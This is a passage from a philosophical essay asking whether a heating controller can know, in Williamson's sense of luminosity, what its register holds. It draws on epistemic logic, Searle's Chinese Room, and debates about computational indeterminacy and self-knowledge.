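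In their main example, a sender has one bit to pass to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. The sender sends the bit every round until an acknowledgement arrives. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends an acknowledgement every round. When the receiver's local state is "received 1", the sender's bit is 1 in every global state compatible with it, so the receiver knows the bit. When the acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows. The receiver never knows whether its acknowledgement got through, because the sender's silence could also mean that the line is losing the sender's messages. Talking about knowledge is useful here because if the sender stopped before it knew that the receiver knew, the receiver might never get the bit.

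The sender in the example doesn't need a mind. Fagin and colleagues admit that this use of the word may seem strange, but they find it useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires".

### The proof that luminous means local

Fagin and colleagues do not discuss luminosity, so this paragraph applies Williamson's terms to their model. A case is a global state with component i as its subject, and a condition is the set of global states in which it obtains. Their definition of knowledge does not depend on anything i might still do to find something out, so being in a position to know is the same as knowing. A condition C is therefore luminous for i if and only if, in every global state in which C obtains, i knows that C obtains.

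A condition is local to i if its truth depends only on i's local state. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Su (2002), in *Modal Logics with a Linear Hierarchy of Local Propositional Quantifiers*, describe this in terms of blocks, where two global states are in the same block if i has the same local state in both. A local condition holds either at every state in a block or at none.

A condition is luminous for i exactly when it is local to i. The proof has two halves:

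- Suppose that C is local to i, and take any global state s in which C obtains. C also obtains in every other global state in which i has the same local state, because C depends on nothing else. So i knows in s that C obtains, and since s could be any such state, C is luminous for i.
- Suppose that C is luminous for i, and take two global states s and t in which i has the same local state. If C obtains in s, then i knows this in s, so C obtains in t as well. The same reasoning runs from t to s. So C never differs between two states that are alike for i, which makes it local.

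Knowing is always local. Suppose that i knows in s that p, and that i has the same local state in t. Then p holds in every global state where i has that local state, so i also knows in t that p. Since knowing is local, it is also luminous, which means that whenever i knows something, it knows that it knows it. Philosophers call this the KK principle.

Ignorance is local too, since a condition and its opposite depend on the same facts. A component that does not know that p therefore knows that it does not know it. The philosopher Smithies calls a condition strongly luminous if one can always know whether it obtains. In this model every luminous condition is strongly luminous, so the case where R holds 0 needs no separate argument.

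If the controller's local state consists of the values of R and W, then "R holds 1" is local to the controller, and so luminous, even before the program copies R into W.

### Two components with one bit each

Suppose components A and B hold one bit each and all four combinations are possible. The label 10 denotes the global state in which A's bit is 1 and B's bit is 0. A condition is any set of these four states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 conditions.

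A's local state divides the four global states into the blocks {00, 01} and {10, 11}. A local condition either includes or excludes each block, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 conditions local to A. Two are constant, and the other two, "my bit is 0" and "my bit is 1", are not trivial in that sense. The remaining twelve of the sixteen conditions are not luminous for A. The table gives examples of each kind.

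| Condition | Obtains in | A knows it in | Luminous for A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's bit is 1 | 10, 11 | 10, 11 | yes |
| A's bit is 0 | 00, 01 | 00, 01 | yes |
| A's bit is 0 or 1 | all four | all four | yes, but constant |
| A's bit is both 0 and 1 | none | none | yes, but constant |
| At least one bit is 1 | 01, 10, 11 | 10, 11 | no |
| The two bits are equal | 00, 11 | none | no |
| B's bit is 1 | 01, 11 | none | no |

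A knows that at least one bit is 1 exactly when its own bit is 1. In state 01 at least one bit is 1, but A doesn't know it, since A's local state would be the same in 00. Williamson counts conditions as the same if they obtain in the same cases, so A's knowing that at least one bit is 1 is the same condition as A's bit being 1.

What a component knows depends on which global states belong to the system. If B always copies A, only 00 and 11 can arise, so A knows B's bit and B knows A's. Likewise, if the copy never fails, a component consisting of W alone knows at the branch what R holds. But if the system also includes one possible run in which the copy fails, leaving R at 0 and W at 1, that component no longer knows in any state that R holds 1, because W can hold 1 whichever value R has. A component that contains both R and W still knows when R holds 1, because its state includes R's value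 whether or not the copy fails.

That last result holds even if the program never reads R. On this definition, a controller that stored the sensor's output in R and never read it would still know what R holds.

### Knowing without being able to answer

Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external, meaning that someone reasoning about the system ascribes it to the components. They do not assume that a component computes what it knows or can answer questions about it. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, say outright that a process "cannot answer questions based on its knowledge" in this sense. They contrast this notion with the older approach in artificial intelligence, which ascribes knowledge to a machine based on the information stored in its data structures, such as logical formulas.

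The difference is large when a component's state determines a fact that is hard to work out. Suppose a component stores a chess position, including whose move it is. Whether White can force a win depends only on the position, so this condition is local to the component and therefore luminous for it. But for many positions nobody can work out the answer. Fagin and colleagues use the same chess example to show that it can be hard to compute whether a simple statement about a state is true.

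Constant conditions raise the same difficulty. An unproved theorem holds in every global state, so in the model every component knows it. Williamson avoids this result by using guises, which the model doesn't include. Fagin and colleagues accept that their agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they know, and devote later chapters to notions of knowledge without this property.

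One of these is algorithmic knowledge, on which a component knows something only if it has a procedure that returns the answer when asked. Fagin and colleagues give the example of a knowledge base, a component that receives facts about an outside world and answers queries about it. On the external definition, it should reply "yes" if it knows that the answer is yes, "no" if it knows that the answer is no, and "I don't know" otherwise. They prove that, under simple assumptions, it knows exactly what follows logically from the facts it has received. Checking this by brute force means going through every combination of truth values, and 30 basic statements have more than a billion. A knowledge base that stops searching after a second may therefore reply "I don't know" when, on the external definition, it does know.

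"R holds 1" does much better than the chess condition on this stricter test. A routine that loads R, compares it with 1 and returns "yes" if they match will return "yes" whenever R holds 1. The heating controller as described has no such routine, only a branch that runs the furnace and does not respond to questions. An engineer could add the routine with a few instructions, and "R holds 1" would then be luminous in the algorithmic sense too. This result does not follow from the definition alone, since the routine could be missing or contain a mistake. It is therefore better evidence of access than the proof, and it raises again the question of how reliable a readout is.

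### Sameness and similarity

The proof that luminous means local uses the same reasoning as Williamson's result, though the two look opposed. The proof still works if we replace "i has the same local state" with "is very similar" and assume, for simplicity, that one knows that C obtains exactly when C obtains in all very similar cases. It then shows that a condition is luminous exactly when one cannot pass from a case in which it obtains to a very similar case in which it does not. On the cold morning, each step is very similar to the next, so a luminous condition that obtains at dawn must still obtain at noon. Only constant conditions meet this requirement. Williamson holds only that truth in similar cases is necessary for knowledge, not that it is sufficient, but his conclusion needs only the half of the proof that relies on necessity.

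The difference is in the relation between cases. If i has the same local state in s and t, and the same in t and u, then it has the same in s and u. This property, transitivity, sorts global states into separate blocks. Similarity is not transitive, so a chain of cases, each similar to the next, can run from dawn to noon. Blocks seem right for R's value at the branch, because no case lies between R's holding 0 and R's holding 1, but they would be a poor model of the woman's feelings.

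KK fails on the chain because it depends on transitivity, which the chain lacks. In the eleven-step morning, the woman stops knowing that she feels cold after step 5. If knowing something always requires that it also be true at neighbouring steps, she stops knowing that she knows it after step 4. Each further "knows that she knows" removes one more step, and with seven "knows" the claim is false at every step, even at dawn when she is freezing.

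### Stalnaker on knowing that one knows

The component model makes knowledge luminous as automatically as it makes R's value luminous, so the luminosity of knowledge matters to the register. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, knowledge is a luminous state if KK is true, so an argument against luminosity also threatens KK. An independent reason to accept KK would show that at least this part of the model doesn't hold merely by definition.

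*On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (Stalnaker 2006) presents a system that keeps KK but drops the claim that whoever fails to know something knows that she fails to. In this system, people know what they believe and what they don't, but they lack the same access to whether those beliefs are true, which knowledge also requires. Belief here is strong belief, so someone who believes that p also believes that she knows that p.

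Suppose Anna falsely believes that her train leaves at nine. She doesn't know this, because it is false, but she believes that she knows it. If she knew that she didn't know it, she would also believe that she didn't, and her beliefs would contradict each other. So she doesn't know that she doesn't know. This ordinary mistake is impossible in the component model, where ignorance is always luminous. De Rizzo makes a similar distinction. He thinks that the margin-for-error argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge but does not simply extend to belief.

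Stalnaker's system shows that someone can accept KK without claiming that people always recognise their own ignorance. But the system assumes KK, so it is not by itself a reason to believe KK. Stalnaker and others have since defended KK directly against Williamson. One way to defend it is to say that a subject knows that p if p is true and the subject is in a state that, under normal conditions, occurs only when p is true.

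We can try this on a component consisting of W alone, where copying from R to W normally works but can fail. When R and W both hold 1, the component knows that R holds 1, because in every normal case W holds 1 only if R does. The component has this knowledge in every normal case where W holds 1, so it also knows that it knows, as KK requires. When the copy fails and leaves W at 1 and R at 0, the component does not know that R holds 1. It also does not know that it lacks this knowledge, because in normal cases with W at 1 it does know. Its situation is then like Anna's.

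The argument works because the same cases count as normal whichever case is actual. A follower of Williamson would reply that what matters is which cases are close to the actual one, and these change as the actual case changes. If the copying circuit wears out over ten years, a failure is remote in the first year and close in the last, and there may be a time when the component knows that R holds 1 but could easily have lacked that knowledge. On this view, KK fails for the same reason as it does on the cold morning. Neither side can settle the dispute by choosing a model, because they disagree about whether knowledge depends on a fixed standard of normality or on a range of cases that changes with the knower's situation.

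Halpern, in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, thinks the two sides may be using different notions of knowledge. He discusses Williamson's example of someone who looks at a crowd without knowing how many people are in it, and argues that, very roughly, Williamson's "know" corresponds to Halpern's "report". The argument might stall in the component model. Suppose the person's local state is her visual impression, which can occur with any crowd of 340 to 360 people. If there are exactly 340, she knows that there are not 339, because her impression never occurs with 339. Williamson would find this far too precise for a glance, and he has a point if "know" means what she could sensibly report. But in the model she knows whatever her impression rules out, whether or not she can tell exactly which impression she has.

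In *Fragile Knowledge*, Goldstein gives up KK but keeps a weaker principle, on which anyone who knows that she doesn't know that she knows something doesn't know it. His reason is that it sounds wrong to assert something while admitting that you don't know whether you know it. The principle is compatible with a margin for error, and it holds in the eleven-step morning. At step 5 the woman knows that she feels cold but doesn't know that she knows it, and she is unaware of this second-order ignorance. She knows about it only from step 6, when she no longer knows that she feels cold. Goldstein's principle also holds for the component that contains R, but only because KK holds there.

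### What the proof owes to the definition

Fagin and colleagues assume that a local state contains all the information to which the agent has access. Anyone who puts R into the controller's local state has therefore already granted that the controller has access to R, and the proof only restates this assumption. Fagin and colleagues also say that the modeller has to decide what a local state includes. In a game of poker, for example, the modeller must decide whether a player's state includes his unhappy childhood. If it does, the player knows about his childhood throughout the game, and if it doesn't, he doesn't know about it, although nothing about the player has changed.

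The proof also applies to objects that nobody would credit with self-knowledge. A light switch has two positions, and "I am on" is local to the switch, so it is luminous for the switch. This knowledge is no achievement, so if R's luminosity comes from the same proof, R's knowledge is insubstantial in one of the two senses of the word.

The best defence of real access is that the modeller can't freely choose what goes into the controller's local state. The wiring lets the controller's next step depend on R but not on a register in the house next door, so a modeller who included the neighbour's register would get the controller's behaviour wrong. Local conditions also matter for everything else a component knows. Engelhardt and colleagues show that a component i knows that p exactly when some true condition local to i guarantees that p. For example, the sender knows that the receiver has the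 bit because "I have received an acknowledgement" is local to the sender, is true, and could not be true unless the receiver had the bit. This local condition is useful because it allows the sender to stop sending.

This answer shows that which conditions are local to the machine is a fact about the machine, not a matter of definition. It does not show that being luminous adds anything to being local. Once we know that the controller contains R and that its branch depends on R, we learn nothing more about it from being told that it knows what R holds. The same is true of the switch, which contains its own setting, on which the lamp depends. Anyone who thinks the controller knows something about itself that the switch doesn't must therefore point to something the external definition leaves out, such as a routine that can return an answer when asked.

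## The view that the machine does not know its register state at all

A routine that returned "yes" whenever R held 1 would distinguish the controller from a light switch, but it might not give the controller any knowledge. A bathroom scale displays the right weight, but nobody thinks it knows the weight. A sceptic can likewise claim that the controller never knows what R holds, even with the routine.

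If the sceptic is right, R's holding 1 is much further from luminous than feeling cold is. Williamson's woman may fail to know she feels cold only near the point where the feeling stops, but the controller would not know R holds 1 even at six in the morning, hours before R changes.

The sceptic should grant that the controller can be the subject of a case, and argue that it is never in a position to know what R holds. If the sceptic instead claims that no machine is a subject at all, then the condition that R holds 1 obtains in no case, and the sceptic would have to call it luminous, though only trivially.

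### Copying without believing

In the argument from exactness, W's holding 1 counted as the controller's belief that R holds 1. Most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. If copying a bit is not believing anything, and nothing else in the controller is a belief, then the controller knows nothing, however well W follows R.

An exact reading can't make up for a missing belief. A controller without beliefs has no false ones, but only trivially. Safety distinguishes good beliefs from bad ones, so it doesn't apply here. Luminosity requires only being in a position to know, but that doesn't help either. Someone too busy to notice her pain would form the belief if she considered the question, whereas the controller can only copy R again, and the sceptic will say that a second copy is no more a belief than the first.

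Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief. A common example is a nervous pupil who writes down the right year for a battle and is sure she is guessing, although she learned the date long ago. She seems to have known the date without believing her answer. If so, stored information that reliably produces the right answer may be enough for knowledge, and a register stores information.

The pupil example gives less support than it seems to for the claim that the controller knows its register state. The pupil understands the question and writes down a year as the date of a battle, but she lacks confidence. Her case therefore suggests that one can know something without being convinced of it, but not that one can know it without being in any state that represents it as true. A defender could drop that requirement too by adopting the external definition of knowledge, but that definition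 also implies that the light switch knows its own setting.

The dispute is therefore about whether W's holding 1 has content. Williamson links belief to action by saying that one believes what one is willing to use as a premise. This does not settle the dispute, because a premise has content, as when a person reasons from the claim that the room is cold. The branch runs the furnace when W holds 1, but the sceptic argues that W's holding 1 need not be a claim about anything.

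### Searle on syntax and content

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a program alone never supplies content, and he restates it briefly in his lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990). He argues that a program is purely formal, whereas a mind has contents, and that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor enough for it, so a program by itself cannot constitute a mind.

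Searle illustrates this with the Chinese Room. He understands no Chinese, and he imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and, as an MIT course text quotes him, a rule book in English for matching the symbols with other Chinese symbols. By following the rule book, he could carry out every step of a program for understanding Chinese and still not understand a word. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, traces the premise about syntax to the fact that the same syntactic system can be interpreted in infinitely many ways.

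Searle argues against the idea that minds are programs, but his premise applies to W too. If we move the chip from the heating controller to a water tank, and connect its input to a float and its output to a pump, the same program copies R into W and runs the pump whenever W holds 1. In the house, a 1 in W might mean that the room is cold, and at the tank it might mean that the water is low. The program is the same in both places, so it doesn't determine which of these a 1 in W means.

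There are several well-known replies:

- The systems reply grants that the man does not understand Chinese but attributes understanding to the whole system of man, rule book and baskets. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system is inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. The defender of the controller was always talking about the whole machine and not about W, so this exchange leaves the dispute where it was.
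- The robot reply connects the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to things in the world. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man more symbols. The controller already has its sensor and its furnace, so anyone convinced by the robot reply should take the controller's case more seriously than that of a program running in isolation.
- Another reply, which Searle himself describes, relies on proof theory. Within certain limits, the syntactic relations between sentences mirror the semantic relations between the propositions they express, so a machine with the right syntax may need nothing else. But the mirroring concerns relations. A proof that goes through for cold rooms and furnaces also goes through for low tanks and pumps.

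Other theories treat content as a natural relation that a machine could have. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir lists theories on which content depends on a state's functional role, its causes, or a history of learning or evolution. He adds that none has given a fully satisfactory account of mental content. Several of these theories imply, as Searle holds, that the program alone does not fix content, but they differ from his view on whether something else in or around a machine could.

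This argument doesn't prove the sceptic's view. Searle's premise is about a program by itself, but the controller is a physical device wired to a furnace. The premise shows only that a program's copying 1 into W isn't enough to make W's holding 1 a belief. To conclude that the controller has no beliefs, the sceptic also needs something like Searle's positive view, summarised in the SIUE notes, that brains cause minds and that any other system that causes minds must duplicate the relevant causal powers of the brain. Hardly anyone thinks a heating controller does this, but that confidence comes from how little the controller does. It wouldn't automatically extend to a more complicated machine that read a register in the same way.

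The sceptic also has an objection specific to self-knowledge. To know that R holds 1, the controller needs a state that is about R. W holds a copy of R's value, but a copy of something is not usually about it. A photocopy of a shopping list lists milk and eggs and doesn't describe the original list. If R's holding 1 means that the room is cold, then W's holding 1 most naturally means the same. The controller would then have a belief about the room but none about its register.

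### One gate, two functions

Even if the controller has beliefs about R, a sceptic can ask whether the hardware makes it true that R holds 1 rather than 0. The standard example is a logic gate, a small circuit with two inputs and one output. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, takes from the philosopher Mark Sprevak a gate whose wires can each be at 0 volts or 5 volts, and whose output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. The table shows the gate's behaviour, followed by two translations of it.

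| Inputs | Output | If 5 V counts as 1 | If 5 V counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is the function AND, whose value is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The fourth is OR, whose value is 1 when at least one input is 1. The circuit is the same across the columns. By convention, engineers usually count the higher voltage as 1, but the gate would work the same way if they didn't.

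Two functions are duals if swapping 0 and 1 turns each into the other. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir note in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that AND and OR are duals, but OR and XOR are not (XOR outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1). So swapping the labels doesn't let a gate compute any function one likes.

If each wire can have its own convention for which state counts as 1, a gate with two inputs and one output has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 labellings. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, lists the eight different functions that a single gate computes under them. He concludes that there is no objective way to assign 0 and 1 to the two states of a bit cell, and that a computer cannot think unambiguously even of a number. For example, a register of eight cells that are all high except the last holds 254 on the usual convention, 1 if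 high counts as 0, and −2 if the program uses the usual code for negative whole numbers.

None of these authors discusses luminosity, but what they say has a consequence for the controller. Suppose R's cell is high whenever the sensor reads under 18 °C. One engineer calls high "1" and writes in her manual that the furnace runs if W holds 1. Another calls high "0" and writes that the furnace runs if W holds 0. Both describe the same chip correctly. On a cold morning, R holds 1 according to the first manual and 0 according to the second.

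The difficulty is sharper if we let the convention vary from case to case, as the temperature does. There are then four kinds of case.

| R's cell | Convention | Does R hold 1? |
|---|---|---|
| high | high counts as 1 | yes |
| high | high counts as 0 | no |
| low | high counts as 1 | no |
| low | high counts as 0 | yes |

The controller contains the cell but not the convention, so its state does not differ between the first two rows or between the last two. Each of its states is compatible with R holding 1 and with R holding 0. The controller therefore never knows that R holds 1, even on the external definition, on which it knows anything that its local state guarantees. Component A likewise never knew whether its bit was equal to B's. The argument from labels thus reaches further in one respect than the argument from belief, which does not apply to a definition of knowledge that leaves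 belief out.

### Is there any syntax in the machine?

Searle goes further. On his view, it is up to an observer which state counts as 1 and whether the states count as symbols at all. He says he should have seen this ten years earlier, when he devised the Chinese Room and assumed that describing a computer in terms of syntax raised no problem.

Searle argues that we define carburettors and thermostats by their physical effects, so they cannot be made of just any material. By contrast, he says, we define a computer as something whose states can be assigned 0s and 1s, and people have described computers made of water pipes, cats and mice, and pigeons. Searle infers that the physics matters only because it has to permit this assignment, and that the assignment comes from outside the machine. He claims that on the textbook definition, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar,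 because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program.

His case does not depend on the wall. He allows that a tighter definition that required causal relations among the program's states could probably exclude it. Even then, he thinks, a state would be computational only relative to someone who assigned it a role or an interpretation, and replacing talk of 0s and 1s with talk of "discrete states" would not change this. He compares computers to chairs. We could find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would not function as chairs until somebody used or regarded them as chairs. As Preston reads him, this also supports the conclusion about content: whether a state has a given content doesn't depend on observers, so computation, which does depend on them, cannot be enough to give a state its content.

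A sceptic about the controller can conclude from this that if R's holding 1 is like a rock's being a seat, then it consists partly in what people do with the machine, and no amount of copying inside the machine could reveal it.

But Searle classes thermostats with carburettors rather than computers, and the heating controller is a thermostat. A high voltage in R causes a high voltage in W, which turns on the furnace, and this would continue even if everyone forgot what the chip was for. Searle also accepts that we can discover patterns in physical events, though he would deny that a pattern amounts to computation until somebody interprets it. The defender can concede this, because the claim was that the controller can know which state its register is in, and R can be in one of two states without anyone calling them computational.

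In Müller's comparison, we determine which stars belong to a constellation, but not which things are stars. "R holds 1" looks like a claim about a constellation, while "R's cell is in the state that starts the furnace" looks like a claim about a star.

### A gate with three levels

So far the ambiguity has been in the labels, and the two voltages have always counted as different states. Shagrir describes a gate where the grouping of voltages into states is also ambiguous. Its wires can carry a low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10) voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe the gate with only two values, one has to group medium with either low or high.

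| Inputs | Output | Medium grouped with low | Medium grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

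The gate computes AND under one grouping and OR under the other, and high counts as 1 in both. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this functional indeterminacy, and the ambiguity of labels interpretative indeterminacy. They point out that a device can have either without the other.

A device may implement several formal structures at once, and the one we classify it by may change with its job. For instance, a sensor that uses one structure to see might use another if someone moved it to a place where its job was to hear. Shagrir uses the three-level gate to argue that content determines which structure counts. The gate computes AND if low and medium both stand for zero and high stands for one, but OR if medium also stands for one.

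This is a more serious threat to the register than the two manuals were. Suppose a controller's register cell has three levels, and the cell was high yesterday and is medium this morning. Whether R is in the same state as yesterday depends on whether medium and high are grouped together. If content settles the grouping, and content depends on things outside the chip, then R could be in a different computational state even if the chip were exactly as it is. The ambiguity would affect "R is in this state" as well as "R holds 1".

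In a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), Shagrir says that where the internal states in such examples have no content at all, the system's computational identity is "truly" indeterminate. If the argument from belief persuades us that W has no content, a sceptic could add that there is often no fact about which two-valued state a three-level register is in, and so nothing to know.

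### What the readout settles

Dewhurst replies to Sprevak and Shagrir using Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation. On this account, a computer is a mechanism whose parts transform strings of digits, and a digit is a discrete physical unit that the processing parts respond to. Two digits differ because some processor treats them differently, so we can distinguish them without saying what either stands for.

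Dewhurst illustrates this with the mirror image of the gate in the first table, a gate whose output is at 0 volts only when both inputs are. In isolation, either gate could serve as an AND gate under a suitable labelling. But if both are connected to the same two inputs, one at 0 volts and the other at 5, the original gate gives 0 volts and its mirror image gives 5. The two gates therefore differ whichever voltage one calls 1. Dewhurst accepts that neither is determinately the AND gate until someone assigns logical values, but he argues that the computational facts are there before that assignment. The wall that runs WordStar doesn't worry him much, since it contains nothing that resembles digits or processors.

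The controller's readout does the same for R. The program runs the furnace only when W is high, so high and low are different states for the controller, while all high voltages within the cell's normal range are the same state. The three-level controller isn't much harder to handle. If its branch runs the furnace on both medium and high, the readout groups those two levels together. If it runs the furnace at half power on medium and full power on high, the readout distinguishes three states, and we have no reason to reduce them to two.

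Shagrir objects that this creates too many kinds of machine. Suppose a factory makes a batch of sensors that all do their job with the same two-valued structure, but some have a third level that the job never uses. On Dewhurst's account these are different computational systems, which Shagrir thinks is wrong. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, his account might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. He is unsure how best to respond, but suggests letting experts decide which physical differences are relevant. This is a real problem for a theory that sorts computers into kinds, but it matters very little to the defender of luminosity, because luminosity depends on whether one controller can tell its own states apart.

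According to Shagrir, Piccinini agrees that a device's context helps determine what it computes but denies that the context has to involve content. On Piccinini's view, the keyboard and display may be enough context for a computer, and sensory receptors and muscle fibres for a brain. Frances Egan, who thinks that content is only a gloss on computational theories, repeats one of Shagrir's examples in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. A system receives signals from two sensors and moves an arm. If the arm moves when either sensor is stimulated, we would describe the system as an OR gate, and if it moves only when both are, as an AND gate.

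Shagrir doubts that movements settle what a gate computes. Suppose that a high output moves the arm and that medium and low outputs seem not to, which favours AND. More careful measurement then shows that a medium output moves the arm a little. Whether the gate computes AND or OR now depends on whether a little movement counts as movement, so the indeterminacy has only shifted from the voltages to the arm. The objection is a good one for arms, which can move by any amount, but the heating controller's furnace is either running or off. Even so, the furnace determines only which state of R starts it, and that does not make the state a 1.

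### Which condition is left to know

The program runs the furnace when R is in one of its two states, the run state, and not when R is in the other, the rest state. The argument from labels does not undermine the condition that R is in the run state. According to both engineers, this condition holds on a cold morning, whatever their manuals call the state, and it isn't constant, because R is in the rest state at noon.

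Describing what is left as "R is in this state" is riskier. If "this state" means whichever state R is in at the time, then R is always in this state, just as everybody is always here. The condition would then obtain whenever the controller has a register, and Williamson could count it among his trivial exceptions. The condition is substantial only if "this state" refers to a particular state that R could fail to be in. The controller has a basis for that distinction, because its two states lead to different actions.

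Whether R's holding 1 is luminous depends on what "1" means. If "R holds 1" means that R is in whichever state the current convention assigns to 1, it is partly about a convention, and the controller has no access to conventions. On this reading the sceptic is right that R's holding 1 is not luminous, provided that the convention is different in some of the cases considered. But engineers normally use "1" as a name for one of the two states. "R holds 1" is then the same condition as "R is in the run state", just as drinking water is the same condition as drinking H₂O. The controller does not need to know the name "1" to know that R is in that state, just as a person does not need to know the English word "pain" to know that she is in pain.

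The argument from labels therefore rules out knowledge of a label but not knowledge of the state. The sceptic's other argument, from belief, is much stronger, more because the controller does so little with W than because of Searle's general premise.

The remaining condition differs slightly from the one we started with, though. A cell can be high in a machine that never reads it, but R can't be in the run state in such a machine, because if someone cuts the connection between R and W, neither state of R starts the furnace. Controllers with no copy instruction were exceptions to the luminosity of "R's cell is high", and the defender had to exclude them by assumption. They aren't exceptions to the luminosity of "R is in the run state", because R is never in that state in these controllers.

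## Whether reading a state is separate from being in it

Treating "R holds 1" as a name for the run state deals with controllers that never read R, but not with a controller whose copy of R to W works on most mornings and fails on one. On that morning, R is in the state that normally starts the furnace, but W holds 0 and the furnace stays off. Luminosity covers every case in which a condition obtains, so one such failure might be enough to show that R's holding 1 is not luminous.

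The defender could answer that the controller needs no copy because it is aware of R's value just by holding it. But if the reading is a separate event from R's holding 1, either can happen without the other, and luminosity may fail. If the reading is nothing more than R's holding 1, it can't be missing when R holds 1, but then it is unclear that the controller has found anything out. The first problem applies to the argument from exactness, which relied on a separate copy, and the second to the proof that luminous means local, which relied on none.

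### A separate reading can fail or come late

Copying takes time and uses parts other than R, so it can go wrong in several ways. Not every failure counts against luminosity, because the controller may be able to try again. In each row of the following table, R holds 1 for at least a moment.

| What happens | R | W at the branch | Can the controller still find out that R holds 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
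| The copy works | 1 | 1 | it already has |
| Interference spoils one copy | 1 | 0 | yes, by copying again |
| The wire from R to W has snapped | 1 | 0 | no |
| R holds 1 only between two copies | 1, then 0 | 0 | no |

Interference doesn't threaten luminosity, because the controller can correct the mistake with its next copy. A snapped wire is a more serious problem, because further copies won't help. A defender of luminosity can't reply that an electrician could mend the wire. By that standard, a woman in a windowless room would be in a position to know whether it is snowing outside, because somebody could install a window.

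For the last row, suppose that the sensor's circuit sets R by itself and the program only copies R into W once a second. If somebody opens the front door and the reading dips below 18 °C for less than half a second, R can change to 1 and back to 0 between two copies. Copying a thousand times a second would catch this draught but could still miss a shorter one. Even when a copy catches the 1, R may have changed back by the time the copy reaches W, so W records what R held a moment ago. That delay doesn't matter for heating a house, but the condition was that R holds 1 *now*.

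The original controller avoids the problem because its program sets R itself and doesn't change it until after the branch. Whether its readout is exact therefore depends on the order of the instructions as well as on the circuit. A machine in which several parts can write to the same register won't automatically have an exact readout.

### A reading that cannot fail

Philosophers also disagree about whether people have direct access to their own minds. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, contrast orthodox accounts, on which a person's mind is directly present to itself, with accounts that deny this. On one alternative account, people understand themselves by applying the theory of mind they use on others to their own behaviour. The controller's copy fits the alternative accounts better because it can be wrong.

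Removing W and letting the program branch on R directly doesn't close the gap, because a branch can also fail. The defender has to say that R's holding 1 is itself the controller's awareness that R holds 1. Weatherson's self-presenting states are like this. In Mr Davis's case the identity would be an interesting discovery, because feeling cold makes him reach for a blanket, believing that he feels cold lets him answer a doctor's question, and one brain state might turn out to do both. R only starts the furnace, and calling its value a belief about R doesn't give it a second function.

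Tyler Burge's self-verifying thoughts show how a reading could be infallible. Thinking "I am now thinking that water is wet" involves thinking that water is wet, so the thought is true whenever someone thinks it. A machine could have something similar if a report contained the reported bit. Suppose that a tag next to R means "the bit beside this tag is the value reported". The report is then correct whatever R holds, because R is part of it. But the report would be just as correct if nothing ever used it, and attaching the tag doesn't make R's value available to any other part of the machine. Burge's kind of thought also doesn't extend to feelings, because thinking that one feels cold doesn't make one feel cold.

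The defender could accept that nothing has been found out and say that self-knowledge doesn't require finding anything out. Srinivasan lists Sydney Shoemaker and Crispin Wright among those who hold that such knowledge is a conceptual truth rather than an achievement. On this view, it doesn't have to meet the usual requirement of reliability, so Williamson's argument doesn't apply. Srinivasan replies that philosophers often adopt these accounts because they want to vindicate luminosity, so the accounts lend it little independent support. She adds that whether feelings and beliefs are connected in this way is partly an empirical question.

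For the controller, we can answer the empirical question from the circuit diagram. A wire connects R to W, and it can break regardless of our concepts. It would be a conceptual truth that the controller knows what R holds only if we used "know" to mean merely holding a value, as the light switch holds its setting.

### A belief grounded in the state itself

Johnson (2021), in *Disjunctive luminosity*, describes a position between the two sides of the dilemma. In this view, a belief about one's own state can be mistaken but needs no method to connect it to the state. People usually base beliefs on methods such as inference, observation or testimony. Johnson thinks that when someone correctly believes she is in pain, the pain itself warrants the belief. If a friend asked why she believed it, she would naturally answer "because I am in pain".

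Johnson accepts the safety principle, that if one knows something on a certain basis, one could not easily have believed it falsely on the same basis. Suppose that on the cold morning the woman still believes she feels cold a millisecond after the feeling has stopped. Her earlier, true belief was based on the feeling of cold, which has now gone, so her false belief must have a different basis. The false belief therefore doesn't make the true one unsafe, even if she could not tell the two situations apart.

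On this view, the controller's R holding 1 both causes and warrants W's holding 1. A fault that left W at 1 while R held 0 would not undermine the controller's knowledge on good mornings, since the stray 1 in W would have a different basis. This helps the defender, but it does not address the snapped wire in the table, which leaves W at 0 while R holds 1, so that there is no belief for R to warrant.

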